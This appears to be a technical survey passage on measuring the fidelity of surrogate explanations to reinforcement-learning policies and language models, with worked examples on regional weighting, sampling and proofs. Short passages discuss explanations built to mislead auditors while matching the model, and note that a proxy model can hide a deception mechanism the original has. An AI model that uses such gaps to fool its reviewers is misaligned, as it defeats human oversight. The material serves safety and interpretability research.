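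For continuous actions, SCRIM suggests a natural form of consequence-weighted fidelity, with C(s) as the weight and squared error as the loss. Ciftci and colleagues prove that, for small errors, the return an imitator loses is at most

E[C(s) ‖π̂(s) − π(s)‖²] / ((1 − γ)ε²)

plus smaller terms, where γ is the discount factor and the states come from the expert's own (discounted) distribution. The proof assumes that the Q-values are exact and smooth and that the expert's action is locally the best one, so it does not guarantee anything about the trained score.

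### Whose Q-values should set the weights?

The Q-values in that bound belong to the imitator, whereas VIPER uses the policy's. Both choices are sound because each pairs the states one model visits with the other model's Q-values. VIPER's theory measures how much return each action would lose in the surrogate's states if the policy then took over, while the SCRIM bound measures the loss in the expert's states if the imitator then took over. The measure went wrong for the drone with the flat battery because it paired the policy's states with the policy's Q-values, which are calculated as if the policy will soon repair any mistake.

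The policy's Q-values have a more serious weakness for a safety review. If the policy takes the worst available action, V(s) equals the minimum Q-value and the stakes are zero, so VIPER gives no weight to the states where the policy makes its worst mistakes. Replacing V(s) with the largest Q-value fixes this, but the measure can still miss states where the policy will fail whichever action is taken first. For example, if the policy always drops the pole when the cart nears the left end of the track, it will do so whichever way we push the cart there before it takes over. Every action then has nearly the same low Q-value, and the state looks unimportant.

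Both problems arise even when the Q-values are exact. In practice, a network usually estimates them, and the estimates can be poor for actions the policy rarely tried. When Ciftci and colleagues used a critic from halfway through training, disturbing the high-scoring steps did no more damage than disturbing random ones in three of their four tasks. With a simulator, we can avoid learned estimates by restarting from the same state, trying each action, and letting the policy finish the episode. For 1,000 states, five actions and 20 repetitions of each action, that takes 100,000 partial episodes, which is feasible for cart-pole but may not be for a detailed driving simulator.

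The reward may also omit a harm that people care about. Huang and colleagues describe a car whose policy treats red lights and pedestrians on crossings as critical, but not pedestrians who step into the road elsewhere. They argue that a person should take control in states that the person considers critical and the policy does not. However, people may not notice that a critical state is missing from a list. In a separate study of 72 people watching Pong, those who saw the policy take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it much less, but leaving out an important critical state did not significantly reduce trust.

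A review should therefore use weights from other sources as well as the policy. Before anyone looks at the policy's Q-values, task experts can list situations they consider dangerous and rate how bad a mistake would be in each. A more capable controller, or a planner with access to the simulator, can supply a second set of Q-values. If fidelity is 98% with the policy's own weights and 80% with the experts' weights, the surrogate is least reliable in situations that the policy's values underrate, and combining the two scores would hide this.

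### Safety reviews and human takeover

Consequence-weighted fidelity suits a safety review because a reviewer has limited time and cares most about the decisions that could cause harm. It is most informative when reported alongside the plain score on the same states. If plain fidelity is 97.9% and weighted fidelity is 85%, the disagreements are concentrated in states where a wrong action has serious consequences. If weighted fidelity is higher than plain fidelity, most disagreements are in states where the choice of action matters little. The plain score is better for describing the policy's routine habits, such as which lane a car prefers on an empty road, because the weights would remove most of that behaviour.

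The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², shows how much precision the weighting loses. It is roughly the number of equally weighted states that would give the same precision. If 200 of 20,000 states have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, it is about 780, so reviewers may need to collect extra high-stakes states.

The measure also suits decisions about when a person should take over, provided that we count false alarms and missed failures separately. Suppose operators use a surrogate to predict whether a car will brake in 1,000 equally dangerous situations, and the car fails to brake in 50 of them. One surrogate predicts all 50 failures but raises 20 false alarms. Another raises no false alarms but misses 20 failures. Both have a weighted fidelity of 98%, but the first leads operators to intervene unnecessarily 20 times, while the second gives them no warning in 20 situations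 where the car fails to brake.

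## How does a specific question decide which states count?

People often want to know something narrower than how a policy behaves overall or in dangerous moments. A warehouse manager may ask why a robot braked at one corner, or what it does when someone walks past. Bewley counts states as "interesting" if they are relevant to a particular question about the policy. To judge an explanation that answers such a question, we should measure its agreement with the policy on those states.

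Suppose the robot spends 90% of its steps in aisles, 9% at junctions and 1% near people, and a team has fitted two surrogates to its policy.

| Region | Share of steps | Surrogate A agrees | Surrogate B agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisles | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| Junctions | 9% | 90% | 92% |
| Near people | 1% | 40% | 98% |
| All states | 100% | 97.6% | 94.8% |

The agreement within one region is the surrogate's regional fidelity. If the regions don't overlap and together cover every state, overall fidelity is the sum of the regional figures, each weighted by how often the policy visits the region:

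F = Σ p_k F_k,

where p_k is the share of steps in region k and F_k is the fidelity there. For surrogate A, this is 0.90 × 99% + 0.09 × 90% + 0.01 × 40% = 97.6%.

A scores higher overall because its 4-point lead in the aisles adds 3.6 points to the total, while B's 58-point lead near people adds only 0.58. But B is the better explanation for someone who asks what the robot does near people, since A is wrong there more often than it is right. B would also score higher overall at a site where the robot spent more than about 5.6% of its steps near people, with the rest still split ten to one between aisles and junctions. A reader couldn't infer A's weakness near people from its overall score, because the region is so small that the bound ε/p doesn't limit A's error there.

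### Turning a question into a set of states

"What does it do near people?" is the easiest kind of question to translate into weights on states. The team defines a region, such as all states with a person within 2 metres, and gives every state in it a weight of 1 and every other state a weight of 0. The definition should use people's true positions, from the simulator or a separate camera, because the robot's own detections would leave out any people it missed.

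"When does it turn left?" asks about an action, so the relevant states are those where the policy turns left or the surrogate predicts that it will. Suppose that in 10,000 recorded states the policy turns left 300 times, and the surrogate predicts 250 left turns, 200 of them correctly. The surrogate's recall, the share of the policy's left turns that it predicts, is 200/300, or 67%. Its precision, the share of its predicted left turns that are correct, is 200/250, or 80%. There are 350 relevant states, and thei two agree in 57% of them. Across all the recorded states, they agree on whether the policy turns left 98.5% of the time, which makes the surrogate look much better at answering this question than it is.

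If we test only the states where the policy turns left, a surrogate that always turns left scores 100%. Adding the states where the surrogate turns left fixes this, but each surrogate is then tested on a slightly different set of states, so precision and recall are more useful than the 57% for comparing surrogates. A worker who steps aside whenever the explanation predicts a left turn needs high recall, while someone looking for the cause of the left turns will be misled by low precision.

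"Why did it brake and not swerve?" concerns the states where the two actions compete. If the policy outputs probabilities, these could be the states where braking and swerving are its two likeliest actions and their probabilities differ by less than 0.2. If it outputs only an action, the team can look for pairs of similar states where the policy brakes in one and swerves in the other, and count the pairs in which the surrogate gets both right. A surrogate that always brakes would be right in half of these states but in none of the pairs. (These need not be critical states, since either action may do.)

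Surrogates are likely to do worst on this kind of question. In Burger's experiment with 50 local surrogates, the network gave the two classes almost equal probability at each chosen input, and the surrogates' error was about twice as large near those inputs as overall. Only 4.3% of the test points lay within 0.3 of the chosen input and 78.3% lay more than 0.7 away, so the overall average mostly reflected points far from the boundary between the classes. On a scale where a constant guess scores 0, the surrogates averaged 0.26 within 0.3 of the chosen input and 0.79 beyond 0.7.

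### How large is the neighbourhood of one decision?

"Why did it brake here?" is about a single state, but the test has to cover nearby states too, because a useful answer describes how the policy's action would change if the situation were slightly different. Agreement in the single state explains nothing and is easy to achieve, since even a surrogate that always brakes agrees with the policy there.

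The best-known method for explanations of this kind is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed for classifiers. LIME makes many altered copies of an input x, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. Copies close to x count for more. The weight of a copy z is

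π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The linear model minimises the weighted squared error. (The π_x here is a weight and has nothing to do with the policy π.)

In the general formula for fidelity, π_x(z) replaces w(s), so the kernel width is part of the measure. Suppose we test a surrogate on equal numbers of states at distances of 0.5 and 2 from the state where the robot braked, and it disagrees with the policy in 5% of the near states and 30% of the far ones. With σ = 1, the far states have almost no weight and local fidelity is 94%. With σ = 3, local fidelity is 85%. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists the kernel width among the sensitive settings that LIME users have to tune, along with the distance measure and the method of generating altered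 copies. All three need to be reported with a local fidelity score.

Global fidelity implies local fidelity only if it is perfect. Surrogate A has a global fidelity of 97.6% and is still wrong in most states near people. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, but they state that global fidelity would imply local fidelity without adding this condition.

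#### Testing on states other than the ones used for fitting

Many studies use the same generator of altered copies both to fit the surrogate and to measure its fidelity. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, for example, compute R² on generated points around each input. Their formula weights every point equally, although the surrogate was fitted with more weight on points near the input.

Burger's definition of fidelity keeps the fitting and evaluation distributions separate. He tested how much the choice of generator matters, using census records and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For each of 250 records, he fitted local surrogates to points from several generators and scored them on the 50 most similar held-out real records. Surrogates fitted with LIME's own generator had an average squared error of 0.0172, compared with 0.0064 for surrogates fitted to resampled real neighbours.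 An anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's points as unusual, compared with 10% of real held-out records. LIME's generator also differs from the resampling in how widely it spreads its points, so the unusual points may not fully explain the larger error.

In the same experiment, high local fidelity did not guarantee a stable explanation. When Burger shuffled features among the real neighbours before fitting, the surrogates' errors stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the feature with the largest coefficient changed in 16% to 20% of cases. It changed in 8% of cases even when he only drew a fresh sample from the same neighbours. Two equally faithful surrogates could therefore lead to different explanations of why the robot braked, one based on its speed and the other on the distance to a shelf.

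Careless alterations to a state produce situations that cannot occur. If a policy always slows the robot down near walls, adding independent noise to speed and position will create states in which the robot travels at full speed half a metre from a wall. In another of Burger's experiments, adding random noise to census records made about 73% of them physically impossible, mostly by producing negative capital gains or losses. It is safer to test a local explanation on recorded states close to the state being explained, or on states the robot could reach from it.

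*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) defines a state's neighbourhood as all the states within N moves of it, and measures the distance between two states by the most likely path between them under the policy. In a grid world with four rooms, this grouped the squares almost exactly by room, although the method had no map. A distance based on coordinates would treat two squares on opposite sides of a wall as neighbours, even though they are many moves apart. The neighbourhood can grow quickly with N, since a game with five actions has up to 5^N sequences of moves. In a small version of Pac-Man, however, many sequences ended in the same state, and the neighbourhood grew as if there were only two or three actions. The paper uses the neighbourhood to find the policy's intermediate goals rather than to fit a surrogate, but it would serve equally well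 as an evaluation distribution for "why did it brake here?".

### Letting the user name the regions

A region can also shape the explanation itself. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) gives the example of a user who wants to know how a medical model treats patients over 50 compared with patients under 30. Even a faithful general explanation of the model may not mention age.

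*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduces MUSE (model understanding through subspace explanations), which takes the user's question as an input. MUSE produces if-then rules on two levels. The outer conditions divide the inputs into regions, and the inner rules describe what the model does in each region. A doctor who names exercise and smoking gets outer conditions built only from those two features. An optimiser then searches for a small set of rules that agree with the model, cover most of the data and rarely overlap. MUSE explains classifiers, but a policy with a few discrete actions is a classifier of states. A warehouse manager could therefore, in principle, name "distance to the nearest person" and get separate rules for near and far.

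Naming a region doesn't guarantee faithful rules there. MUSE's penalty for disagreement is a count over the whole dataset, so it has the same weighting problem as the robot example. In 20,000 recorded states, rules that were wrong every time near people would add 200 disagreements, as many as a 1.1% error rate in the aisles would add. To prevent this, the team could weight the states so that each named region has the same total weight. The penalty also omits states that match no rule. These states receive the model's most common answer by default, and a regional fidelity score should include them.

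If different surrogates are best in different regions, a team can combine them. Using A in the aisles and B everywhere else gives a fidelity of 98.4% overall, higher than either alone, and 98% near people, but the reader then has to learn two explanations. *Incremental XAI* (2024) criticises earlier region-by-region methods, including MUSE, for ignoring the effort of remembering and relating the separate parts. Its method gives one base explanation for the largest region and describes each smaller region by how it differs from the base.

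The rules may score high in the right region and still use different features from the policy, like the tree that split on the cart's velocity. *How do I fool you?* (2019) modified MUSE to produce misleading, high-fidelity explanations that include the features the designer wants users to see and leave out prohibited ones. Testing on inputs chosen to break the correlation between the two kinds of feature would expose many such explanations.

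### Does the explanation predict behaviour on altered inputs?

Researchers mainly test language models' explanations, which are usually written in prose, on altered inputs. Prose can't output an action, so a person or a second model has to read it and predict what the first model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a typical procedure. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's new answer, then predicts it again after also reading the model's explanation. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness in this test counterfactual simulatability.

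In the terms used so far, the predictor and the explanation together form the surrogate, and the altered questions are the evaluation distribution. The predictor can often guess the answer without help, so only the improvement counts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (F_with − F_without) / (1 − F_without).

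If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. This is the corrected fidelity used earlier for the self-driving car, but the baseline is now the unaided predictor instead of the constant guess.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. In six of their seven datasets, the altered question in each pair described another real record that differed in at most two features. The models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Much of this may come from information that any sensible explanation would supply. Replacing a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer reduced the gain by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Without explanations, one predictor wrongly predicted a changed answer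 in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations roughly halved these errors.

The team also reports that 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. That label is too strong for some of these cases, because the definition doesn't require any of the predictors to have been right beforehand.

#### The choice of alterations changes the result

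For one model, Mayne and colleagues altered up to one, three or five features, and the gain fell steadily as the limit rose. We would expect this of a local explanation. The average gain also ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 43% on diabetes records.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) keeps the explanations fixed and varies only the method of altering the questions. One method replaces a key term, turning "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car. Another changes a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", and a third adds background facts. The ranking of the methods depended on the predictor. Replacing terms usually produced the largest improvement for a weaker predictor, while changing quantifiers was among the best methods for a stronger one. Adding facts helped the stronger predictor reach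 63% accuracy without any explanation, against 41% for the weaker one, so explanations had less room to help it. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger one.

Testing on a narrow set of alterations can make a result look much better than it is. Many studies plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and test whether the explanation reveals that the hint mattered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would this change your answer?* that the training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

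Karvonen and colleagues built a broader test from real conversations, with about 9% of the prompts taken from agent transcripts. An investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. A predictor then has to judge whether a given edit changes the behaviour.

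The team used this test to judge the outputs of three tools that read a model's internal activity, treating each output as an explanation. None of the tools helped the predictor beyond what it could infer from the transcript. One tool's descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did. These results apply to clear-cut edits, because the test counts an edit as effective if it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, counts it as ineffective if the change is at most 15, and excludes the rest.

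#### Altered inputs for agents

Most of this evidence comes from single answers. An agent acts over many steps, and a different instruction changes both its actions and the environment's responses. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers a language model that manages a communications network. A simulator is needed to find out what would have happened if the operator had asked for something else, because the network would have responded to different commands. A team that only wants to test an explanation of the agent's next action can avoid the simulator by altering one recorded state and querying the agent once.

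Researchers can also alter the agent's reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point. If an explanation presents that step as decisive, the final answer should usually change.

Scoring is harder when actions are text, because the same words can mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that hides from a bear in the woods, and asks what it would do if a lion approached in the jungle. The paper suggests predicting a more abstract property of the action, such as whether it shows courage. This changes the loss ℓ in the general formula. If the explanation is that the agent avoids confrontation, it would be right whether the agent hides in a cave or climbs a tree.

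Behaviour can be predicted well without an explanation that people can read. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate model to forecast a reasoning model's behaviour from one example of its reasoning. If such a forecaster predicts much better than a person who has an explanation, the behaviour was predictable and the explanation left something out.

### How to sample a region the policy rarely visits

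A precise score for one region requires enough states from that region. If a team draws 3,000 of the robot's states at random, only about 30 will be near people, and the standard error of surrogate A's 40% score there is 9 percentage points. If the team can find 1,000 states near people, it can instead draw 1,000 from each of the three regions, which reduces that error to 1.5 points. The team can still recover the overall score by weighting the three regional scores by the known visit shares. The standard error of the overall score rises only from 0.28 to 0.30 points. These standard errors assume that the states are independent.

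Recordings may not contain that many, but a simulator can produce them. A team can place the robot and a person directly in the chosen positions, which is quick but can create encounters that the robot's own driving would never lead to. Alternatively, the team can save the simulator's state a few seconds before each recorded encounter and rerun it from there many times with different random events, while the policy stays in control. These encounters begin the way real ones do, but they can't include kinds of encounter that are missing from the recordings, so a team may need both methods.

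Resetting usually changes the mix of states within the region. Suppose 90% of the robot's real steps near people are slow and 10% are fast, but the resets produce equal numbers of each. Surrogate B agrees with the policy in 99% of the slow states and 89% of the fast ones, so its unweighted score on the reset states is 94%. Importance weights of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for slow states and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for fast ones restore the real mix and give 98%, the figure in the table. The weighting reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 reset states to about 610. If the question is only about fast encounters, the right answer is the unweighted 89% for those states.

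A large effective sample size doesn't prove that the sample covers the region. If the resets had produced only slow encounters and the team had weighted them equally, the effective sample size would be the full 1,000, but the sample would provide no information about fast encounters.

#### When there are no disagreements

A rare region often yields a small sample in which the surrogate and the policy always agree. Their true rate of disagreement, p, may still be above zero. The chance of n agreements in a row is (1 − p)^n if the states are independent. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

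p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 30 agreements without a failure, the surrogate could still be wrong about 10% of the time. Showing that regional fidelity is at least 99% takes about 300 agreements, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. A single disagreement raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Steps from the same encounter are not independent, so it is safer to apply the rule to encounters. Suppose 200 steps of perfect agreement come from 12 encounters with people. Counting steps would suggest a disagreement rate of at most 1.5%, but counting encounters shows only that at most about 22% of them contain a disagreement (the approximation 3/n gives 25%, which is slightly too high because n is small). The rule also applies only to the mix of encounters in the sample and does not guarantee agreement in the most difficult one.

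### Choosing the region after seeing the scores

Anyone who can choose the region can easily choose a favourable one. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the policy 90% of the time everywhere, and a team divides the warehouse into 20 regions and tests 50 independent states in each. There is about a 50% chance that at least one region will score 98% or more, and about a 70% chance that at least one will score 82% or less. A developer could publish the high score and a critic the low one. Both scores would be accurate for the sampled states, even though the surrogate's overall agreement rate is 90% in both regions.

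Choosing where to draw a boundary gives the same freedom. Surrogate A agrees with the policy in 40% of states within 2 metres of a person. If the robot spends another 3% of its steps between 2 and 5 metres from people, and A agrees in 96% of those, redefining "near" as within 5 metres raises A's score to 82%. Reporting fidelity at several distances would show readers how much the score depends on the boundary.

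The same risk arises with altered questions. Hong and Roth treat the sets of alterations where explanations help most as the more informative tests. This makes sense for comparing explanations, since a test where no explanation helps can't separate good ones from bad ones. But the benefit measured on these sets will overstate how much explanations help in general.

The simplest protection is to write down the question and the region's boundaries before computing any scores. A team with good reason to examine many regions should publish the results for all of them and use wider margins. For example, if there are no disagreements in any of 20 regions, the upper bound on the disagreement rate in each should be about 6/n instead of 3/n, so that all 20 bounds hold at once with 95% confidence.

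Searching for bad regions is still worthwhile because it can uncover failures that nobody thought to ask about. The team should search in one set of episodes and measure the fidelity of any region it finds in a separate set. In the warehouse with 20 regions, a region that scored 82% in the search would on average score 90% in the new episodes, but surrogate A's failure near people would show up again.

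## Does fidelity on familiar states support claims about unfamiliar ones?

People often want an explanation to cover situations the policy hasn't encountered yet. A company moving its robots to a warehouse with ramps wants to know how they will behave on a slope. A safety engineer who wants to prove that a drone never collides is making a claim about every state the drone could reach. High fidelity on existing recordings is weak evidence for either purpose, because an explanation can match the policy in every recorded state and still differ from it elsewhere.

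Suppose the cart stays within a metre of the centre of the track in every recorded episode, and the network would push it back if it ever went further. Splitting on the cart's position would then not improve a tree's fit to the recordings. The tree can match every recorded action and still drive the cart off the end of the track. It also gives no warning that it is extrapolating, because every state falls in some leaf and gets an action.

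Even models trained on the same data can agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so any two of them agreed at least 98% of the time. The paper then tested them on strings such as "())(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong. One group of models accepted nearly all of these strings and another rejected most of them. A third, smaller group judged them by the first bracket alone, a rule it did not follow on familiar strings. A model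 that counts, used as a surrogate for one that checks nesting, would have at least 98% fidelity on familiar strings but would be wrong about most of the unfamiliar ones.

### Simplified models of bracket matching

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) measured how well simplified versions of a language model match the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict the type of a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions from their matching opening brackets.

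The trained models appeared to solve the task in two stages. The first layer works out how deeply each position is nested, and the second uses the depth to look back to the right bracket. It does this through attention, which compares a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier position (the key) and gives more weight to the positions that match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

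- keeping only the few dimensions in which the keys and queries vary most
- replacing each key and query with the nearest of a limited number of cluster centres
- putting all the attention on the single best match ("one-hot" attention)

They calculated the dimensions and cluster centres from 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no data.

| Test strings | Original's accuracy | Four dimensions kept | One-hot attention |
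|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with different bracket types | Perfect | Nearly 100% agreement with the original | Faithful |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Much lower agreement | Faithful |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Lower agreement | Less faithful, and slightly more accurate than the original |

Clustering produced the same pattern as reducing the dimensions. The familiar strings were also shorter than most, so the team tested new structures of up to 32 brackets separately from longer ones.

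The errors suggest that the simplified models lost the finer detail the original relied on in harder strings. A version with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The main dimensions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. Those facts are usually enough to find the right bracket in an easy string.

Testing a surrogate on only one kind of unfamiliar input can be misleading. The simplified model with one-hot attention, for example, passed the test on new structures but failed the one on deeper nesting. A reviewer who studied only that model would have expected the original to do better than it did, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety review.

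The team found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention component at a time, and the simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. But they found no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

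These are language models, but the comparison has the same form as for a policy and measures top-1 agreement. The text was supplied in the tests, so the simplified models' mistakes could not compound by leading them into strange states. The lower agreement therefore comes from the unfamiliar inputs alone.

The gaps may differ in size for other surrogates and policies. Friedman and colleagues changed one component and kept the rest of the original network, while a decision tree shares no parts with the policy it imitates. We might expect a tree to extrapolate worse, but they didn't test that. Bracket matching also has one correct rule that applies at any depth, and the original network had largely learned it. A policy for driving or balancing may not follow such a rule outside its training conditions, which would make its behaviour there harder for any surrogate to predict.

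### Does it help to look inside the model?

A surrogate that matches only a policy's actions may compute them differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal workings). Their main examples are sparse proxy models, which reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few readable features. Even these can compute their results differently from the original. Finding no mechanism for deception in the proxy therefore doesn't show that the original has none. The proxy may also contain mechanisms that the original lacks.

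The review suggests testing a proxy with interchange interventions. Suppose that, according to a tree, a robot brakes because a person is within 2 metres, and researchers have found where the network represents that distance. They run the network once with a person nearby and once with the person far away, then copy the distance value from the first run into the second. If the tree correctly describes the mechanism, the network should now brake.

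There is some evidence that internal checks of this kind help with unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer correctly after changes that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices. They identified the intermediate values that a model computes when it answers familiar questions correctly, then checked whether it still computed them after the change. On unfamiliar inputs, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than earlier methods, by about 14% on a standard measure. However, the method predicts only whether an answer will be correct, not what the answer will be, and it requires finding the mechanism first.

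The bracket classifiers complicate this result. Li and colleagues could usually predict a model's rule for unfamiliar strings from its attention patterns on familiar ones. Models whose attention tracked the nesting usually followed the nesting rule. But when the researchers disabled the components that tracked the nesting, some turned out to have been suppressing the rule. A feature can therefore predict behaviour without causing it. However, the team could look for such a correlation across hundreds of models, which someone explaining a single policy usually doesn't have.

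### When does a proof about the surrogate hold for the policy?

Researchers often build surrogates for verification because it is much easier to prove things about a small tree than about a network. Bastani and colleagues took five game states from Pong and calculated how far each could change before VIPER's tree chose a different action. The calculation took under 3 seconds per state. For a neural network, a specialised tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

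A proof about the tree also holds for the network if the two choose the same action in every state that the tree can reach from the permitted starting states. Their episodes are then identical, given the same random events. Disagreements in states the tree never reaches do not affect this result. A high score on a sample of states is not enough, because the two must agree in every reachable state.

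*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) achieves exact agreement by converting the network into a decision tree instead of imitating it. The method works for networks built from ReLU units, each of which outputs zero below a threshold and grows linearly above it. Once we know which units are above their thresholds, the rest of the calculation is linear. The tree therefore tests one unit at a time, then compares the scores of the available actions. Because the two agree exactly, engineers can verify the tree and deploy the network. Verification was up to 21 times faster for a car that has to climb a hill and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. However, each test involves a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the tree is probably a poor explanation for people.

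#### Proofs that tolerate small differences

A property proved for the tree can also hold for the network without exact agreement, as long as the difference between the two has a known limit and the property still holds under differences that large. Suppose the tree's push and the network's never differ by more than 0.2. An engineer can try to prove that the pole stays up for every way of changing the tree's pushes by up to 0.2 each. If the proof succeeds, the pole also stays up under the network, because using the network's pushes is one of those ways. The limit of 0.2 has to hold in every state that the tree could reach with its pushes changed like this.

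With discrete actions, small errors in a model's scores are harmless if they can't change which action scores highest. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses this fact to transfer guarantees from a small extracted controller to a neural one. The transfer requires the right action to outscore every alternative by more than an upper bound on the combined errors, for all valid inputs and for runs of any length.

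*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) proves a similar result for reaching a goal. Suppose one policy settles within a distance d of the goal with probability p, and the distance between the two policies' trajectories is at most Δ. For any positive δ, the other policy then settles within d + δ with probability at least

p − Δ/δ.

If a robot stops within 0.5 metres of its target 99% of the time and Δ is 0.01 metres, the second policy stops within 0.7 metres at least 94% of the time and within 0.55 metres at least 79% of the time.

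#### A bound that is too weak to use

An average fidelity score gives a much weaker guarantee. Farooq and Iqbal state that, for their drones, the networks' probability of a collision is at most the trees' probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this bound is about 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The trees would need a fidelity of about 99.9965% to guarantee that the networks meet the 1% safety limit.

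Their evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulations mentioned earlier, where the networks and trees had similar safety results. Other results differed more. The networks captured all three targets in 48.2% of episodes, and the trees in 43.8%. Farooq and Iqbal think safety transferred better because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when a drone was within a distance of 2 of another drone. That figure is reassuring only if the drones spend much of their time that close together. If they spend 2% of their steps there, the trees disagree with the networks in about 7% of those states, more than three times the overall rate.

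The simulations also cover only random starting positions. Farooq and Iqbal warn that safety results could differ if the drones start in a cluster or near the boundary.

### The losing case in VIPER's toy Pong

Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play a simplified version of Pong, in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to hit a bouncing ball and the game ends if the paddle misses. The network survived for the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test games. They then used VIPER to extract a tree with 31 nodes from the network, and the tree also played perfectly.

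They then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They only needed to show that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it returns there within a fixed number of steps. The ball's motion and the tree's decisions follow linear rules within each region of the state space, so they could write the claim as a logical formula. A solver then searched for a starting state that makes the formula false.

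The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The perfect score over 50 test games had not ruled this out, because it is consistent with a loss rate of up to about 6%.

The original network doesn't lose in this case, so the solver had found a flaw in the tree but not in the policy. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't know whether the network has other losing cases. They could repair the system either by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action or by lengthening the paddle by one unit. With either change, they could prove that the tree never loses, provided the ball starts in the top half and has some minimum vertical speed. But that proof doesn't apply to the network either. They chose the extra question to stop the tree losing and didn't try to match the network's action there.

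#### Was VIPER meant to explain the network?

Bewley doubts that we can learn about the network from VIPER's proofs unless the tree's training states are representative. But Bastani and colleagues aimed to learn policies that are easy to verify. They intend people to use the tree as the policy, and their proofs are about the tree.

Their work on cart-pole is an especially clear example. In engineering, a controller is stable if the system settles back to its goal after a small disturbance. Neither the original network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, so the team extracted a new tree from a different controller with stability guarantees, and proved that tree stable using an approximation of the physics. Switching controllers is sensible when building a replacement, but it would make no sense as a way to investigate the first network.

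Bewley's objection applies to anyone who presents a verified tree as evidence about the network, and in that case it is too mild. Representative training states would make an average fidelity score more meaningful, but a proof has to cover rare states as well.

### Measuring fidelity under changed conditions

If a team can simulate the new conditions, it should run the policy in them and compare the two models' actions directly. A heavier pole, for example, changes which states occur and how often, but it doesn't change either model's action in a given state, as long as the state includes everything the models observe. If the recordings already contain every state that occurs with the heavier pole, the earlier bound relating the loss under two distributions still applies. Otherwise, the team needs new data.

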